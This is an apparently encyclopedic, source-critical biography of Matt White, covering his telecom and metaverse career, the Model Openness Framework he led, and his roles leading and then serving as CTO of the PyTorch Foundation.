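# Matt White: career, Linux Foundation AI posts and leadership of the PyTorch Foundation

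## White's career before his Linux Foundation staff posts

Matt White is Global CTO of AI at the Linux Foundation, the US nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open source projects. He is also chief technology officer of two bodies within it: the PyTorch Foundation, which governs a widely used framework for building neural networks, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees common protocols and tools for AI agents. BEYOND Expo, a technology fair that booked him for its 2026 opening ceremony, also lists him as leader of the Generative AI Commons, an open community, and as first author of the Model Openness Framework, a scheme for grading how open a model release is. Before this work, he worked for telephone and cable companies and then on virtual worlds.

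### What the Linux Foundation is

Open source software carries a licence that lets anyone read, change and pass on its code. Competing companies often depend on the same open source software, and the Linux Foundation gives them a place to maintain it together. The foundation began with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and now also houses Kubernetes, which manages programs across large numbers of machines, and PyTorch. Member companies pay yearly dues, and conference sponsorship brings in more money. On its leadership page, the foundation credits its chief revenue officer, Mike Woster, with turning a membership body that dealt only with the kernel into a "high-growth business" that also sells training and certification and hosts projects. The companies that fund the foundation also control it to a fair degree. Its directors come from Microsoft,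 Meta, Intel, Huawei, Samsung and Oracle, among others, while a few more represent gold-tier members and a handful sit at large.

Vendor-neutral governance means that no single company controls a project, not even the company that wrote it. Usually the original owner transfers the project's name and trademarks to the foundation, and a published charter sets out who decides what. A board of paying members sets the budget and the marketing, while a technical committee, whose members earn their places by contributing, decides what goes into the software. The foundation also employs a few key developers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, is a Linux Foundation Fellow, so he can do that work without working for a company that sells Linux products. This governance is neutral between companies, but the members as a group still supply the money.

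The Linux Foundation contains many smaller foundations, each for one project or field, with its own director and members. Some are umbrella foundations, which host several projects under shared rules and staff. Employees often work for more than one foundation. For example, a press manager listed on the PyTorch Foundation's staff page also handles a foundation for search software and another for software security. Most people active in these foundations, though, work for member companies, universities or themselves and hold committee seats on the side, as White did before he joined the Linux Foundation's staff.

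### Telephone and cable companies

Almost everything public about White's earlier career comes from short biographies published by conferences and employers, and White or his employers probably wrote them. Sessionize, a site that hosts speaker profiles, says that speakers provide the data and that it takes no responsibility for its accuracy. The Metaverse Standards Forum (2023), an industry body with White on its board, credited him with "successfully deploying large-scale AI platforms across the telecom, gaming, media, and entertainment industries", and the PyTorch Foundation's staff page now has the same phrase. Neither page names a platform or a customer. Biographies that agree may share a single source, so documents from the time are much stronger evidence.

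White's biography for AI_dev Europe, a conference where he spoke in June 2024, says he began by programming expert systems in the telecom industry. These programs apply hand-written if-then rules, drawn from human specialists, to jobs such as diagnosing a network fault. The biography gives no employer or year for this work, but it credits him with "nearly 30 years" of experience, which would put the start in the mid-1990s. *New Executive Director*, the PyTorch Foundation's notice of his appointment that same month, gave the figure as "over 25 years". The two figures are compatible but don't establish a start date. IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia, lists him as a senior manager of engineering at Sprint, the American phone carrier, apparently before his first well-described job.

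That job was at Rogers Communications, a Canadian cable and mobile operator, where White designed what the cable trade publication Cablefax called the company's "end-to-end all-IP video platform". Conventional cable television sends every channel to every home on its own band of frequencies, and a set-top box tunes in to one. IP video travels in data packets, like web traffic, so a phone or laptop can play it and the operator needs one kind of network instead of two. "End-to-end" implies that the design covered everything from the intake of programmes to the software on the viewer's device.

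After Rogers, he joined CableLabs, the cable industry's shared research laboratory in Colorado, as principal architect for IP video. He worked on transporting video across the network, the control plane (the signalling that sets up and steers each stream), content processing, and the software on viewers' devices. Cablefax (2015) listed him under that title for a webinar on 20 April 2015 about how cable operators of all sizes could move to internet-based television without overspending. He was also secretary of the Denver chapter of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

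The CableLabs biography does not mention machine learning, which is a little odd because, according to the AI_dev Europe biography, White had concentrated on machine learning and simulation since 2012. A few lines for a cable audience might well leave the subject out. Still, the 2012 date comes from accounts that appeared a decade later, and the evidence from the period shows him as an architect of video networks.

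The years after CableLabs are the hardest to check. IQ.wiki lists White as director of enterprise architecture and technology innovation at Shaw Communications, another Canadian cable company, and then as national director of data science at IBM from 2018 to 2020. None of the speaker biographies mentions Shaw, IBM or Sprint. The IBM post matters most because it would mark his move from networks into full-time data science. It is also the easiest to get wrong because a different Matthew White has worked at IBM Research, so a mention of the name with IBM proves little. The sequence is plausible, but all three posts are unconfirmed without a better source.

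White's job at Amdocs, which sells billing and customer-management software to phone and cable operators, is better documented. AWE, an augmented reality conference, listed him in 2024 as Amdocs's head of AI and data, and IQ.wiki dates the job from 2020 to 2024. The biographies leave out what he built there and for whom.

### Berkeley, and a book that kept moving

White has a bachelor's degree in information technology from York University in Toronto, an MBA from the University of Denver and a master's in data science from the University of California, Berkeley. His CableLabs biography lists the York and Denver degrees, but only later biographies list the Berkeley one, so he probably earned it after he left cable video. Matt White is a common name, but the degrees that the biographies share make it close to certain that the cable architect and the Linux Foundation's CTO are the same man.

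He also taught at Berkeley, but his position there is unclear. In 2023, Open Source Summit North America, a Linux Foundation conference, described him as a member of the "teaching faculty" at the School of Information who taught graduate students computer vision, deep learning and data visualization. Metaverse Safety Week lists generative AI instead of data visualization. IQ.wiki and his profile at The Org, a directory of company staff, instead call him a "Reader in Data Science". At the University of California, a reader is ordinarily an assistant who marks coursework, while British universities have used the title for a senior academic just below professor. The Californian meaning is more likely here, and "teaching faculty" would then overstate his role, unless he held different posts at different times.

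White started his own venture, Berkeley Synthetic, in 2022, according to IQ.wiki. The biographies describe it as a research group that applies AI to physics, natural phenomena, autonomous agents and simulations, but they name no publication, colleague or client. White used it as his public affiliation through 2022 and 2023, while he was also employed at Amdocs, if IQ.wiki's dates are right. He also ran the Silicon Valley Generative AI paper reading group and helped organise the GenAI Collective, a generative AI community. The Org dates the reading group to 2017, but hardly anyone outside research used the phrase "generative AI" then, so either the group has changed its name or the date is too early.

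White also wrote *Generative AI for Business*, a guide for managers. The 2024 AWE biography described it as "soon to be released", while IQ.wiki lists it as published in 2023, which is almost certainly wrong. The wiki's year probably comes from the German bookseller Lehmanns, which lists a publication date of 22 November 2023. Other shops list later dates for the same Wiley hardback. One German listing has 29 April 2025, and the bookseller Tomlinsons lists 31 December 2025 and marks the book "Not yet available".

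There is no good evidence that White's guide ever came out. Wiley seems to have announced it and then postponed it more than once. In 2026 the second-hand dealer ThriftBooks had no copies and no reader reviews. BiggerBooks does offer the guide, with a copyright date of March 2024 and a promise to ship it within two days, but a single listing is weak evidence because online shops fill their catalogues from publishers' advance data and some advertise stock they do not hold.

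### Virtual worlds and the way into the Linux Foundation

The metaverse is the idea of connected 3D virtual worlds that huge numbers of people can occupy at once, each with a sense of being present. It drew heavy investment in 2021 and 2022. Different companies' worlds use different formats and rules, so an object made for one generally does not work in another. In June 2022, companies and standards bodies set up the Metaverse Standards Forum to address such problems. Redmond Channel Partner's *Metaverse Standards Forum Created in the Spirit of Cooperation* (2022) describes a typical project, which takes a 3D object from the authoring tool to display in several engines and confirms that it behaves properly in each.

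White was more interested in property than in graphics. In *Digital Asset Management Domain Exploratory Group Proposal*, White, Smithson and Koh (2022) asked the forum for a group on how people hold, move, trade and protect virtual goods. For example, someone who buys a jacket for an avatar in one world may want to wear it in another. The second world then has to check who owns the jacket, recover any state the first world saved for it, and check whether its own rules allow it. The proposal left file formats and rendering to a separate group. More than 40 people signed up, including some from Microsoft, Meta, Intel and Verizon. Three came from Amdocs, which is weak evidence that White worked there.

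The Metaverse Standards Forum approved the proposal on 21 September 2022. The proposal allowed eight weeks for writing a charter, but the work took five months. The change history in the *Digital Asset Management Working Group Charter* (2023) credits White with the first draft in October 2022 and a restructured version the following January, and the charter lists him as one of four interim chairs. The forum's oversight committee approved the charter on 22 February 2023. White's work on it is better documented than anything else he did before joining the Linux Foundation's staff, because the change history dates from the time and records who wrote what.

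The charter rules out creating any standards. The members were to agree on a definition of a digital asset, survey the standards and software already in use, collect use cases, and pass a list of requirements to the organisations that write standards. The requirements would cover the role of blockchains (shared ledgers that can record ownership), the free movement of goods between virtual worlds, privacy and consumer protection. The planned stages add up to fifteen months. White and the other drafters listed a loss of "industry engagement and momentum" among the risks, and enthusiasm for the metaverse did fade in 2023 as companies turned to generative AI.

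In September 2023 the Metaverse Standards Forum's principal members elected White to its first elected board, which had 11 seats and 27 nominees. Later profiles overstate his role at the forum. The Org lists him as a board member since 2022, a year before that election, and a 2025 biography for All Things Open, a software conference, says he "chairs the Metaverse Standards Forum", though he chaired a working group, not the forum itself. Neil Trevett of the chip company NVIDIA was the forum's president at the time of the election.

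White came to the Linux Foundation through a second metaverse body, the Open Metaverse Foundation. His Open Source Summit and Metaverse Safety Week biographies and The Org all date that body to 2006, but the Linux Foundation announced its intent to form it on 15 December 2022 (Linux Foundation, 2022) and its launch on 18 January 2023 (Linux Foundation, 2023). It launched with Royal O'Brien as executive director and eight interest groups, including one for digital assets and one for AI. The launch announcement presents the foundation as new and does not mention White.

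The year 2006 probably belongs to an older organisation with the same name. web3.lu's *Open Metaverse Foundation* (2013) describes a nonprofit that supported software for Second Life, an online virtual world, and does not mention White. The nonprofit's main project was a code library for writing programs that connect to Second Life. According to Open Hub's *OpenMetaverse*, the software grew out of libsecondlife, a project that was active in 2006.

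The old and new organizations may still be connected. White's September 2022 proposal lists an Open Metaverse Foundation among the groups to work with, three months before the Linux Foundation's announcement, and the February 2023 charter lists him as "Berkeley Synthetic/OMF". Perhaps he and others revived the old name, or took over what remained of the old group, and then brought it to the Linux Foundation. His claim to be a co-founder is believable for 2022, but only the biographies support it for 2006.

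There is stronger evidence for White's seat in the new foundation. By spring 2023, Open Source Summit North America listed him as chair of the new foundation's technical advisory committee, and the listing is credible because the Linux Foundation runs the conference. The programme for the summit, held in Vancouver that May, listed him as chief executive of Berkeley Synthetic. His talk *Synthetic Reality* (2023) covered how AI would shape the metaverse. The Generative AI Commons, which he later directed, opened four months after the summit.

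## Directing the Generative AI Commons

The Generative AI Commons is part of LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's umbrella foundation for AI and data projects. LF AI & Data launched it on 21 September 2023 to advance open source generative AI, especially large language models, under neutral governance (LF AI & Data, 2023). The foundation argued that language models had become popular while access to them stayed limited, which raised worries about ethics, privacy, transparency and intellectual property.

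The launch notice set out five areas of work. The Commons would host language models built from vetted open source components, provide tools for every stage from training a model to using it, and curate open datasets in many languages. It would also develop a framework for judging how open a generative AI project is. The fifth area was public education about AI and attempts to influence legislation.

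The first hosted project was RWKV, a language model that began in the EleutherAI research community under Bo Peng, with computing time from Stability AI. Most language models are transformers, which use all the earlier text each time they produce a word, so long texts require a lot of computation. A recurrent network instead carries forward a summary of fixed size, so it needs less computation to run, but older designs were slow to train because they had to process their training text in order. RWKV can process training text in parallel, as a transformer does, and then run as a recurrent network. Its developers described RWKV, which has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as the first open source AI model to join the Linux Foundation.

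The launch notice quotes Ibrahim Haddad, then executive director of LF AI & Data, and does not mention White. White was director of the Commons by December 2023, when VentureBeat covered his keynote at the Linux Foundation's AI.dev conference. The Commons then had more than 100 active members, a more believable figure for a three-month-old group than the launch notice's "thousands of members", which probably described the wider foundation. Members worked in four workstreams: models and data, frameworks, applications, and education. White promised more hosted models, datasets and applications, and said he wanted AI's future to stay "in the hands of the many". He also described an early version of the openness framework the group had started to write.

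The members delivered the openness framework, but there is much less evidence of progress on the hosting plans. In August 2024, LF AI & Data (2024) merged the two technical workstreams, and by May 2026 only two workstreams remained in the Commons, one on responsible AI and one for exploring new ideas such as AI agents. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a talk by one of the Commons' co-chairs, lists two major deliverables, both of them documents. One is the openness framework, and the other is the Responsible Generative AI Framework, which sets out nine qualities that a responsible system should have, from privacy and fairness to environmental sustainability.

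### Director and chair

White's post was separate from those of the elected chair and vice chair, who represent the Commons within LF AI & Data and the rest of the Linux Foundation. In 2024 LF AI & Data announced the election of Anni Lai of Futurewei, Huawei's US research arm, as chair and Alexy Khrabrov of IBM as vice chair. Later that year it named Arnaud Le Hors, also of IBM, as the new vice chair.

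The election rules that LF AI & Data (2024) approved that August give officers one-year terms and require them to step down if they leave their company. Each member company has one vote, which its representative can cast only after attending at least three of the last four meetings. The rules cover chairs but not directors, so White was probably appointed.

AWE's 2024 biography of White lists him as director of the Generative AI Commons alongside his job at Amdocs. He may have started the Commons work as a side job, or the biography may have been out of date about one of the posts.

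It is less clear when he stopped directing the Commons. In its June 2024 notice of his appointment, the PyTorch Foundation said he was "previously" director of the Commons. But the Linux Foundation's speaker biography for AI_dev Europe, held the same month, lists him in both posts. So does the biography for his February 2025 talk on the openness framework (White, 2025). All Things Open listed him as director later that year, and in 2026 BEYOND Expo called him the "leader" of the Commons.

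LF AI & Data's own *Governing Board, Elected Officers, & Staff*, however, lists Lai and Le Hors as co-chairs of the Commons in 2026, with no director and no mention of White. The LF AI & Data wiki names the same two people as the group's contacts.

White was therefore director by December 2023 and remained so until about June 2024. Conference biographies continued to use the title, so he may have kept it into 2025, but speakers often reuse old biographies. By 2026 Lai and Le Hors were running the Commons, and "leader" was at best an informal description of White's role.

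### The Model Openness Framework

Openwashing means presenting a model as open source when its licence restricts what people may do with it, or when the producer has released little beyond the weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and adapt the model, but they reveal little about the data and methods behind it.

In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Haddad and colleagues (2024) describe several forms of the problem. Some licences forbid people to train other models on a model's outputs, and others force users to negotiate new terms once they meet some condition. Developers also take a model with a restrictive licence, fine-tune it (train it further for their own purpose) and publish the result under an open source licence, which they have no legal right to do. About 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had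 no licence at all.

*The Model Openness Framework* first appeared in March 2024, and the version of 18 October 2024 has seven authors. White is the first and corresponding author. Haddad was also at the Linux Foundation, Cailean Osborne at Oxford, Xiao-Yang Yanglet Liu at Columbia and Le Hors at IBM. Ahmed Abdelmonsef and Sachin Mathew Varghese gave the Commons as their affiliation. The paper later appeared in the programme of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

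The paper distinguishes openness from completeness, which people often confuse. Openness concerns the licence, and a component either has an open licence or does not. Completeness concerns how much of the material behind a model the producer has released. The framework first checks for openness and then grades completeness, so it has no category for "partly open". For example, the paper counts the language model GPT-J as open because it has an Apache 2.0 licence. It excludes BLOOM, a model from a large research collaboration, because BLOOM's licence restricts some uses, even though an earlier scheme had classed both models as open.

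The framework divides a full release into 17 components and three classes. Class III is the lowest, and each higher class includes everything in the one below it.

| Class | Components it adds | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture; final parameters; technical report or research paper; evaluation results; model card; data card; sample outputs (optional) | Using, adapting and redistributing the model, including in products |
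| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools (optional) | Understanding how training worked and checking benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science | Research paper; datasets; data preprocessing code; intermediate parameters; metadata (optional) | Auditing the whole process and reproducing a similar model |

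A model card is a short document about a model's intended uses, performance and risks, and a data card is the equivalent for a dataset. Inference code runs the finished model. *The MOF in a Nutshell*, an earlier summary from LF AI & Data, lists 16 components instead of 17, probably because it counts the final and intermediate parameters as one. A release also needs a configuration file that lists each component and its licence.

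The framework's licence recommendations vary by component. For code, it accepts any licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source. For documents, White and colleagues prefer CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires little more than credit. For parameters, the framework accepts software licences, but White and colleagues prefer a licence written for data because most software licences do not mention data or the right to change and pass on parameters. They worry that a producer could exploit that gap and demand royalties after a model had spread widely, though they call this an untested legal grey area. *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025) explained that by September 2025 the recommendation had changed to OpenMDW, a licence written for whole model releases.

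Training data is an odd exception. A producer must publish it to reach Class I, but may do so under any licence or none. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors say that data must have an open licence, which contradicts their detailed rules. The rules are the better guide because the list of accepted licences agrees with them. A Class I model can therefore come with data that outsiders may inspect but have no clear right to reuse.

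### Grading a release

Suppose a company publishes a language model's final weights under Apache 2.0 and a model card under CC-BY-4.0, but keeps the training code and data to itself. Without the training code, the release can't qualify for Class II, or for Class I, which includes everything in Class II. Class III requires neither the code nor the data, so the release might seem to belong there.

The release still falls short of Class III, which requires six components, including the weights and the model card. The company can put its evaluation results in the model card, and LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) also allows it to include the data card there, so a thorough model card could bring the total to four. The release would still lack a technical report and open source code for the model's architecture. It therefore gets no class, and under the framework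 the company should not call it open.

Adding the report and the architecture code under suitable licences would bring the release up to Class III. For Class II, the company would also have to publish its training, inference and evaluation code and its evaluation data, though it would only have to name any standard benchmarks it used. Publishing the training data without the training code would not raise the grade. If the licence on the weights banned military uses, for example, the release would fail even with all 17 components.

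Companies do this grading themselves. In June 2024 LF AI & Data released a beta version of the Model Openness Tool, a website that applies the framework's rules. The user picks a licence for each component from a menu, and the site treats any component left blank as unreleased. It then works out the class and supplies a badge for the model's web page.

### What the grade leaves out

The main objection to the framework is that a producer could earn a high grade, Class I, by releasing every component of a biased, inaccurate or dangerous model. White and colleagues accept this, and put safety, performance testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) outside the framework's scope. They reply that open models and data let outsiders carry out their own audits.

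That reply is convincing for Class I, where an auditor can search the training data and rerun parts of the process. It is much weaker for Class III, because the paper says that Class III lacks what outsiders would need to confirm all of a producer's claims. The paper also says that most producers release only the architecture and the final weights, so these audits are hardest to do on the most common kind of release.

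The grade also depends on what producers report, which no central body checks. White and colleagues answer that users can file disputes, and that a producer that misrepresents a model will damage its own reputation. This should work for simple facts, because anyone can see whether a file exists and what licence it has. Users would find it far harder to tell whether a published dataset is everything the producer trained on. A false claim about this could go unnoticed for a long time, and it would affect the top grade most.

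Other critics think the lowest grade, Class III, is too easy to get. In an Open Source Initiative forum thread about a draft definition of open source AI, one commenter complained that the Class III components are "barely useful" even for running a model, because the code for doing so belongs to Class II. The authors present Class III as an entry point, but its name is "Open Model", and a casual reader who sees that on a badge may assume much more than the class requires.

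The framework has also been awkward to use. Osborne, one of its authors, said in 2025 that producers found it complicated to match a licence to each component and track licence files across a release. Most users did not understand what the licences meant for them, and might not notice if one component's licence changed. Still, the scheme had some influence outside the Linux Foundation. The Open Source Initiative's checklist for its own definition of open source AI explains how its requirements relate to the framework's three classes.

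### The US AI Safety Institute Consortium

In February 2024 LF AI & Data joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organisations under the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The consortium was to develop guidelines for measuring AI systems and making them safer. The foundation's announcement lists seven authors, including Malaika, with White first.

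Members of the Commons joined all five of the consortium's working groups, which covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic data, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The announcement does not specify which members joined which group, or whether White sat on any of them. It expressed hope that the openness framework and two documents still in progress would be useful contributions. The framework could help with documentation, but it does not cover red-teaming or capability evaluations, so it had little to offer those groups. The announcement is good evidence that the Commons took part, but it came too early to show what its members achieved.

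In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and refocused it on measurement, innovation and AI adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology. FedScoop described the change as part of a continuing shift in approach under President Trump.

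Six task groups now do the consortium's work. One is writing standard templates for documenting datasets and models, similar to the Commons' work on data cards and model cards. Another is resuming earlier work on chemical and biological security. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes but did not have to reapply. NIST's announcement does not list the members, so it is unclear whether LF AI & Data stayed.

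## Leading the PyTorch Foundation and becoming its chief technology officer

On 11 June 2024 the PyTorch Foundation (2024) announced White as its executive director. The Generative AI Commons was a young group that mostly produced documents, whereas much of the AI industry already relied on PyTorch. White ran the foundation until February 2026, when he became its chief technology officer.

### What PyTorch does, and why Meta gave it up

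A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training means finding good values for those numbers. The training program makes a prediction, measures the error, and calculates how a small change in each number would affect it. The program then adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one adjustable number, which starts at 2. Given an input of 3, it predicts 6, but the right answer is 9, so the squared error is 9. At that point, the squared error falls at a rate of 18 per unit increase in the number. With a step size of 0.01, the program raises the number by 0.18, to 2.18, and the next prediction is 6.54, a little closer to 9.

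This is easy to do by hand for one number but impractical for billions. With PyTorch, a developer writes only the prediction and the error measure, in the programming language Python, and the software calculates all the rates of change. It also passes the arithmetic to graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, which do huge numbers of calculations at once. White called PyTorch "the de facto framework of choice for deep learning" in an interview at the 2025 Open Source Summit in Denver, reported in TFiR's *PyTorch Foundation*. Companies had used it for fraud detection and image recognition well before the boom in language models.

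PyTorch began at Facebook, now Meta, and in 2022 Meta handed it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. The foundation's goal was to spread the use of AI tools by supporting vendor-neutral open source projects. Meta probably also wanted chip makers to contribute more engineering work. Every kind of AI chip needs its own supporting code in PyTorch, called a backend, and the chip's maker is usually best placed to write it. Chip makers had less reason to assign engineers to that work while PyTorch belonged to a single company that competed with some of them. The foundation's first board included AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

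White made the same argument about foundations in general in a spring 2026 interview, The Stack's *There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation*. He said that bringing projects under one foundation "provides enough confidence for other organisations and big tech to start ...". He has an interest in saying so, but the chip makers' behaviour supports his claim. According to the PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Conference North America 2026* (2026), Google and Meta have jointly built a backend for Google's TPU chips, and a backend for Amazon's Trainium chips entered public testing in October 2026.

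### The executive director's job

White was also general manager of AI at the Linux Foundation when he took over the PyTorch Foundation. The PyTorch Foundation's notice of his appointment does not describe that job or name his predecessor. His predecessor was probably Ibrahim Haddad, who ran LF AI & Data and represented the PyTorch Foundation in its early years.

White described the executive director's duties in his post about leaving the job, which the PyTorch Foundation (2026) published on 11 February 2026. The director manages the staff and finances, recruits member companies, runs the conferences and community programmes, and oversees committees such as finance and marketing. The director shares responsibility for the foundation's overall direction with the governing board, on which the member companies have seats.

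The director does not control the software, so White could not have ordered PyTorch's maintainers to add a feature. Maintainers are the engineers who accept or reject changes to each project's code, and many of them work for member companies. Joe Spisak, for example, is a PyTorch core maintainer and a product director at Meta. The Technical Advisory Council, chaired by Luca Antiga of the software company Lightning AI, coordinates work that affects several projects.

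He could still make their work easier. Before maintainers accept a change, automated tests check that it doesn't break anything, a practice called continuous integration. These tests are expensive for PyTorch because it has to work on many kinds of chip. White reported that Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA had contributed to the testing system or were about to, and that the foundation couldn't have sustained it without help from members and partners. He also began spreading the tests across several cloud providers to control the cost.

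### From one project to an umbrella foundation

The PyTorch Foundation hosted a single project when White arrived. It became an umbrella foundation around May 2025, when vLLM and DeepSpeed joined. By early July, White had explained the change in Techstrong TV's interview *Exploring the Growth and Mission of the PyTorch Foundation with Matt White* (2025). Ray also joined the foundation around October.

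The three projects do different jobs:

- DeepSpeed spreads the training of a large model across many processors, so that the model does not have to fit into the memory of one.
- vLLM runs a finished model for its users, a stage called inference, and handles many requests at once so that expensive chips do not sit idle.
- Ray divides AI jobs among the machines in a cluster and keeps track of them.

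White told TFiR that the reason for the expansion was that AI work was becoming less "model-centric" and more "system-centric". He divided the work into stages: collecting data, preparing it, training a model, fine-tuning it, running it and deploying it in a product. PyTorch is most important in the middle stages. A company that wants to offer a chatbot also needs tools for the other stages, and those tools have to work well with PyTorch. If one foundation hosts them, their maintainers can plan changes together more easily.

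The projects could have cooperated without sharing a foundation, because anyone may combine open source software. White accepts this, but argues that a foundation's rules make a project more durable, which encourages companies to adopt it and pay for its development. That seems right for a project that depends on one company or university group. How much vLLM gained is less clear, since it already had a large community. The Linux Foundation already had an umbrella for AI projects, LF AI & Data, so the expansion left it with two.

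The foundation added more projects after White became chief technology officer. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026), a progress report from 4 December 2026, lists six, including the new additions Helion and Safetensors. Helion, from Meta, helps programmers write the small, fast routines that run on AI chips. Safetensors, from Hugging Face, is a file format for a model's numerical weights. Some older formats can carry hidden code that runs when someone opens the file, so a downloaded model could infect a computer. A Safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of them.

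### How much of the growth was White's doing

The main source for White's record is his own account in a February 2026 post. He reported that membership had nearly doubled to 33 organisations, which implies that it started at 17 or a little more, and that the main conference had grown from roughly 300 people to more than 3,000. A new programme had almost 50 ambassadors, volunteers who run meetups and workshops and help newcomers. The foundation had also set up its Technical Advisory Council and five working groups, on testing infrastructure, the use of several clouds, AI chips, security, and projects built around PyTorch.

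These figures are plausible, but White did not say when the 300-person conference took place. If it was before June 2024, part of the growth happened under his predecessor.

Demand for AI was also rising everywhere, and companies were clearly eager to join a credible AI foundation, whoever ran it. The Agentic AI Foundation, a newer Linux Foundation body for AI agents, launched in December 2025 and had 146 members by late February. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, attributed the interest to the explosive growth of AI and to companies' trust in the Linux Foundation. By October the foundation had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), about nine times as many as White reported for PyTorch. The comparison is rough, because the two bodies may charge different fees and the newer one counts universities and nonprofits among its members.

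The PyTorch conference also kept growing after White handed over the executive director's job. More than 3,500 people attended in October 2026, under his successor. The growth evidently did not depend on White running the foundation, though he had helped to build the event and was still on the staff.

White deserves more credit for changing the organisation than for its growth in members and conference visitors, which high demand for AI would have brought under almost any competent director. Demand alone would not have created an advisory council, working groups or an ambassador programme. The most important change was the expansion into an umbrella foundation, a role that could easily have gone to LF AI & Data instead. Many other people were involved in all of these changes, as White himself said, and it is hard to tell who first proposed what. White's successor and Spisak both praised him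 warmly, but in the announcement of White's new job, where criticism would have been very surprising.

### The handover to Mark Collier

On 11 February 2026, White announced that Mark Collier would immediately replace him as executive director. White became the PyTorch Foundation's chief technology officer and the Linux Foundation's Global CTO of AI.

Collier had spent most of his career on cloud computing. In 2010 he co-founded OpenStack, open source software for running cloud data centres, and then spent over a decade building a foundation around it. In a PyTorch Foundation post about his move, Collier wrote that this foundation merged with the Linux Foundation in 2025. He then became the Linux Foundation's general manager of AI and infrastructure and executive director of LF AI & Data. White had been general manager of AI in 2024, so Collier had probably taken over much of that job before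 he took over PyTorch.

The handover divided White's old job between him and Collier. Collier took over the finances, staff, events, membership and ambassadors. White kept the technical side: helping the advisory council and working groups, developing the hosted projects, improving the testing system, and running the university and certification programmes. Neither man gained authority over the maintainers, and White promised in his post to preserve "community-led technical governance".

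White explained the change by saying that the foundation had grown and that its pace should depend on "organizational throughput, not leadership bandwidth", meaning that there was too much work for one leader. Collier told The Stack that he needed resources to scale PyTorch. The explanation is believable, since the foundation now had four projects to look after and planned three large conferences for 2026, in Paris, Shanghai and San Jose.

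It is hard to say whether the change was a promotion. White gave up direct control of the PyTorch Foundation's money and staff, but his other title covers AI across the whole Linux Foundation. Public descriptions of that role are vague. BEYOND Expo, for example, described it as leading "technical strategy and ecosystem initiatives".

### White's work as chief technology officer

Collier told The Stack that the chief technology officer's job was mostly about what comes next, especially which projects the foundation should bring in. He and White both wanted projects from every layer of AI software. Safetensors and Helion fit that plan, but White's role in bringing them in is unclear. Helion came from Meta, which had been involved with the foundation from the start, so the foundation probably didn't have to search hard for it.

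White was also building an academic programme to encourage universities to teach the foundation's tools, help graduate students learn good open source practice, and give promising research projects support that might eventually lead them into the foundation. Early partners included Stanford, Caltech, UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. He was developing a short course on how to attract contributors, choose a licence and tell open weights from a fully open model.

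By April the programme had its own working group, which White listed as new in *CTO Keynote*, his slides for the foundation's Paris conference. He also announced an exam of more than 100 questions for developers who want a PyTorch certificate, and presented OpenMVG (Minimum Viable Governance), a ready-made set of files that sets out how a project makes decisions. An AI coding agent can install the files. A small research group could use them to adopt rules that meet the Linux Foundation's neutrality standards without writing its own.

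The third part of his work concerned AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software. The Stack reported that White would work closely with the Agentic AI Foundation's seven working groups, which were bringing in 30 to 40 people from regulated industries, government, universities and technology companies. The groups cover agents' identity, the reliability of their results, security, records of their actions, their place in a company's existing processes, buying and selling, and regulatory compliance.

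The identity group, for example, deals with how an agent proves whom it is acting for and how a person can stay involved when the agent makes a transaction. Member companies chair the groups, as Nalley explained, so White's role was to support them.

### Is White chief technology officer of the Agentic AI Foundation?

Some biographies call White the chief technology officer of the Agentic AI Foundation, which is a separate body from the PyTorch Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's best-known project is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. In October 2026 the foundation added four more projects, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, according to *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

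BEYOND Expo's 2026 biography does so explicitly. In June 2026 the PyTorch Foundation's staff page described him as CTO of the PyTorch Foundation "and AgenticAI at the Linux Foundation", which could mean the Agentic AI Foundation or a broader responsibility for agents within the Linux Foundation.

The evidence against the title is stronger. By 30 June 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's staff page listed Manik Surtani as chief technology officer and did not list White. In *Going All In*, Surtani described leaving the payments company Block to take the job. In November the staff page still had a single post of "CTO and Co-founder", and the foundation's author page for Surtani gives him that title.

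White seems not to have used the title much, even in the spring. His slides for the Paris conference in April give only his PyTorch and Linux Foundation posts. That same month he spoke about agent security with Dawn Song of Berkeley at the Agentic AI Foundation's conference in New York. The MCP Dev Summit (2026) programme listed him under "Linux Foundation/PyTorch Foundation", although the organisers would have had good reason to mention the title if he had been their chief technology officer.

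White is therefore not the Agentic AI Foundation's chief technology officer now, and biographies that say he is are out of date or wrong. He may have held the post temporarily during its first months. The foundation was still settling its leadership that spring, and its executive director explained his move there only on 2 April, in *Why I'm Joining the Agentic AI Foundation* (Gilbert, 2026). Or someone may have wrongly inferred the title from White's work with the seven groups. Surtani's duties now include the foundation's technical working groups, so White's part in them has probably shrunk.

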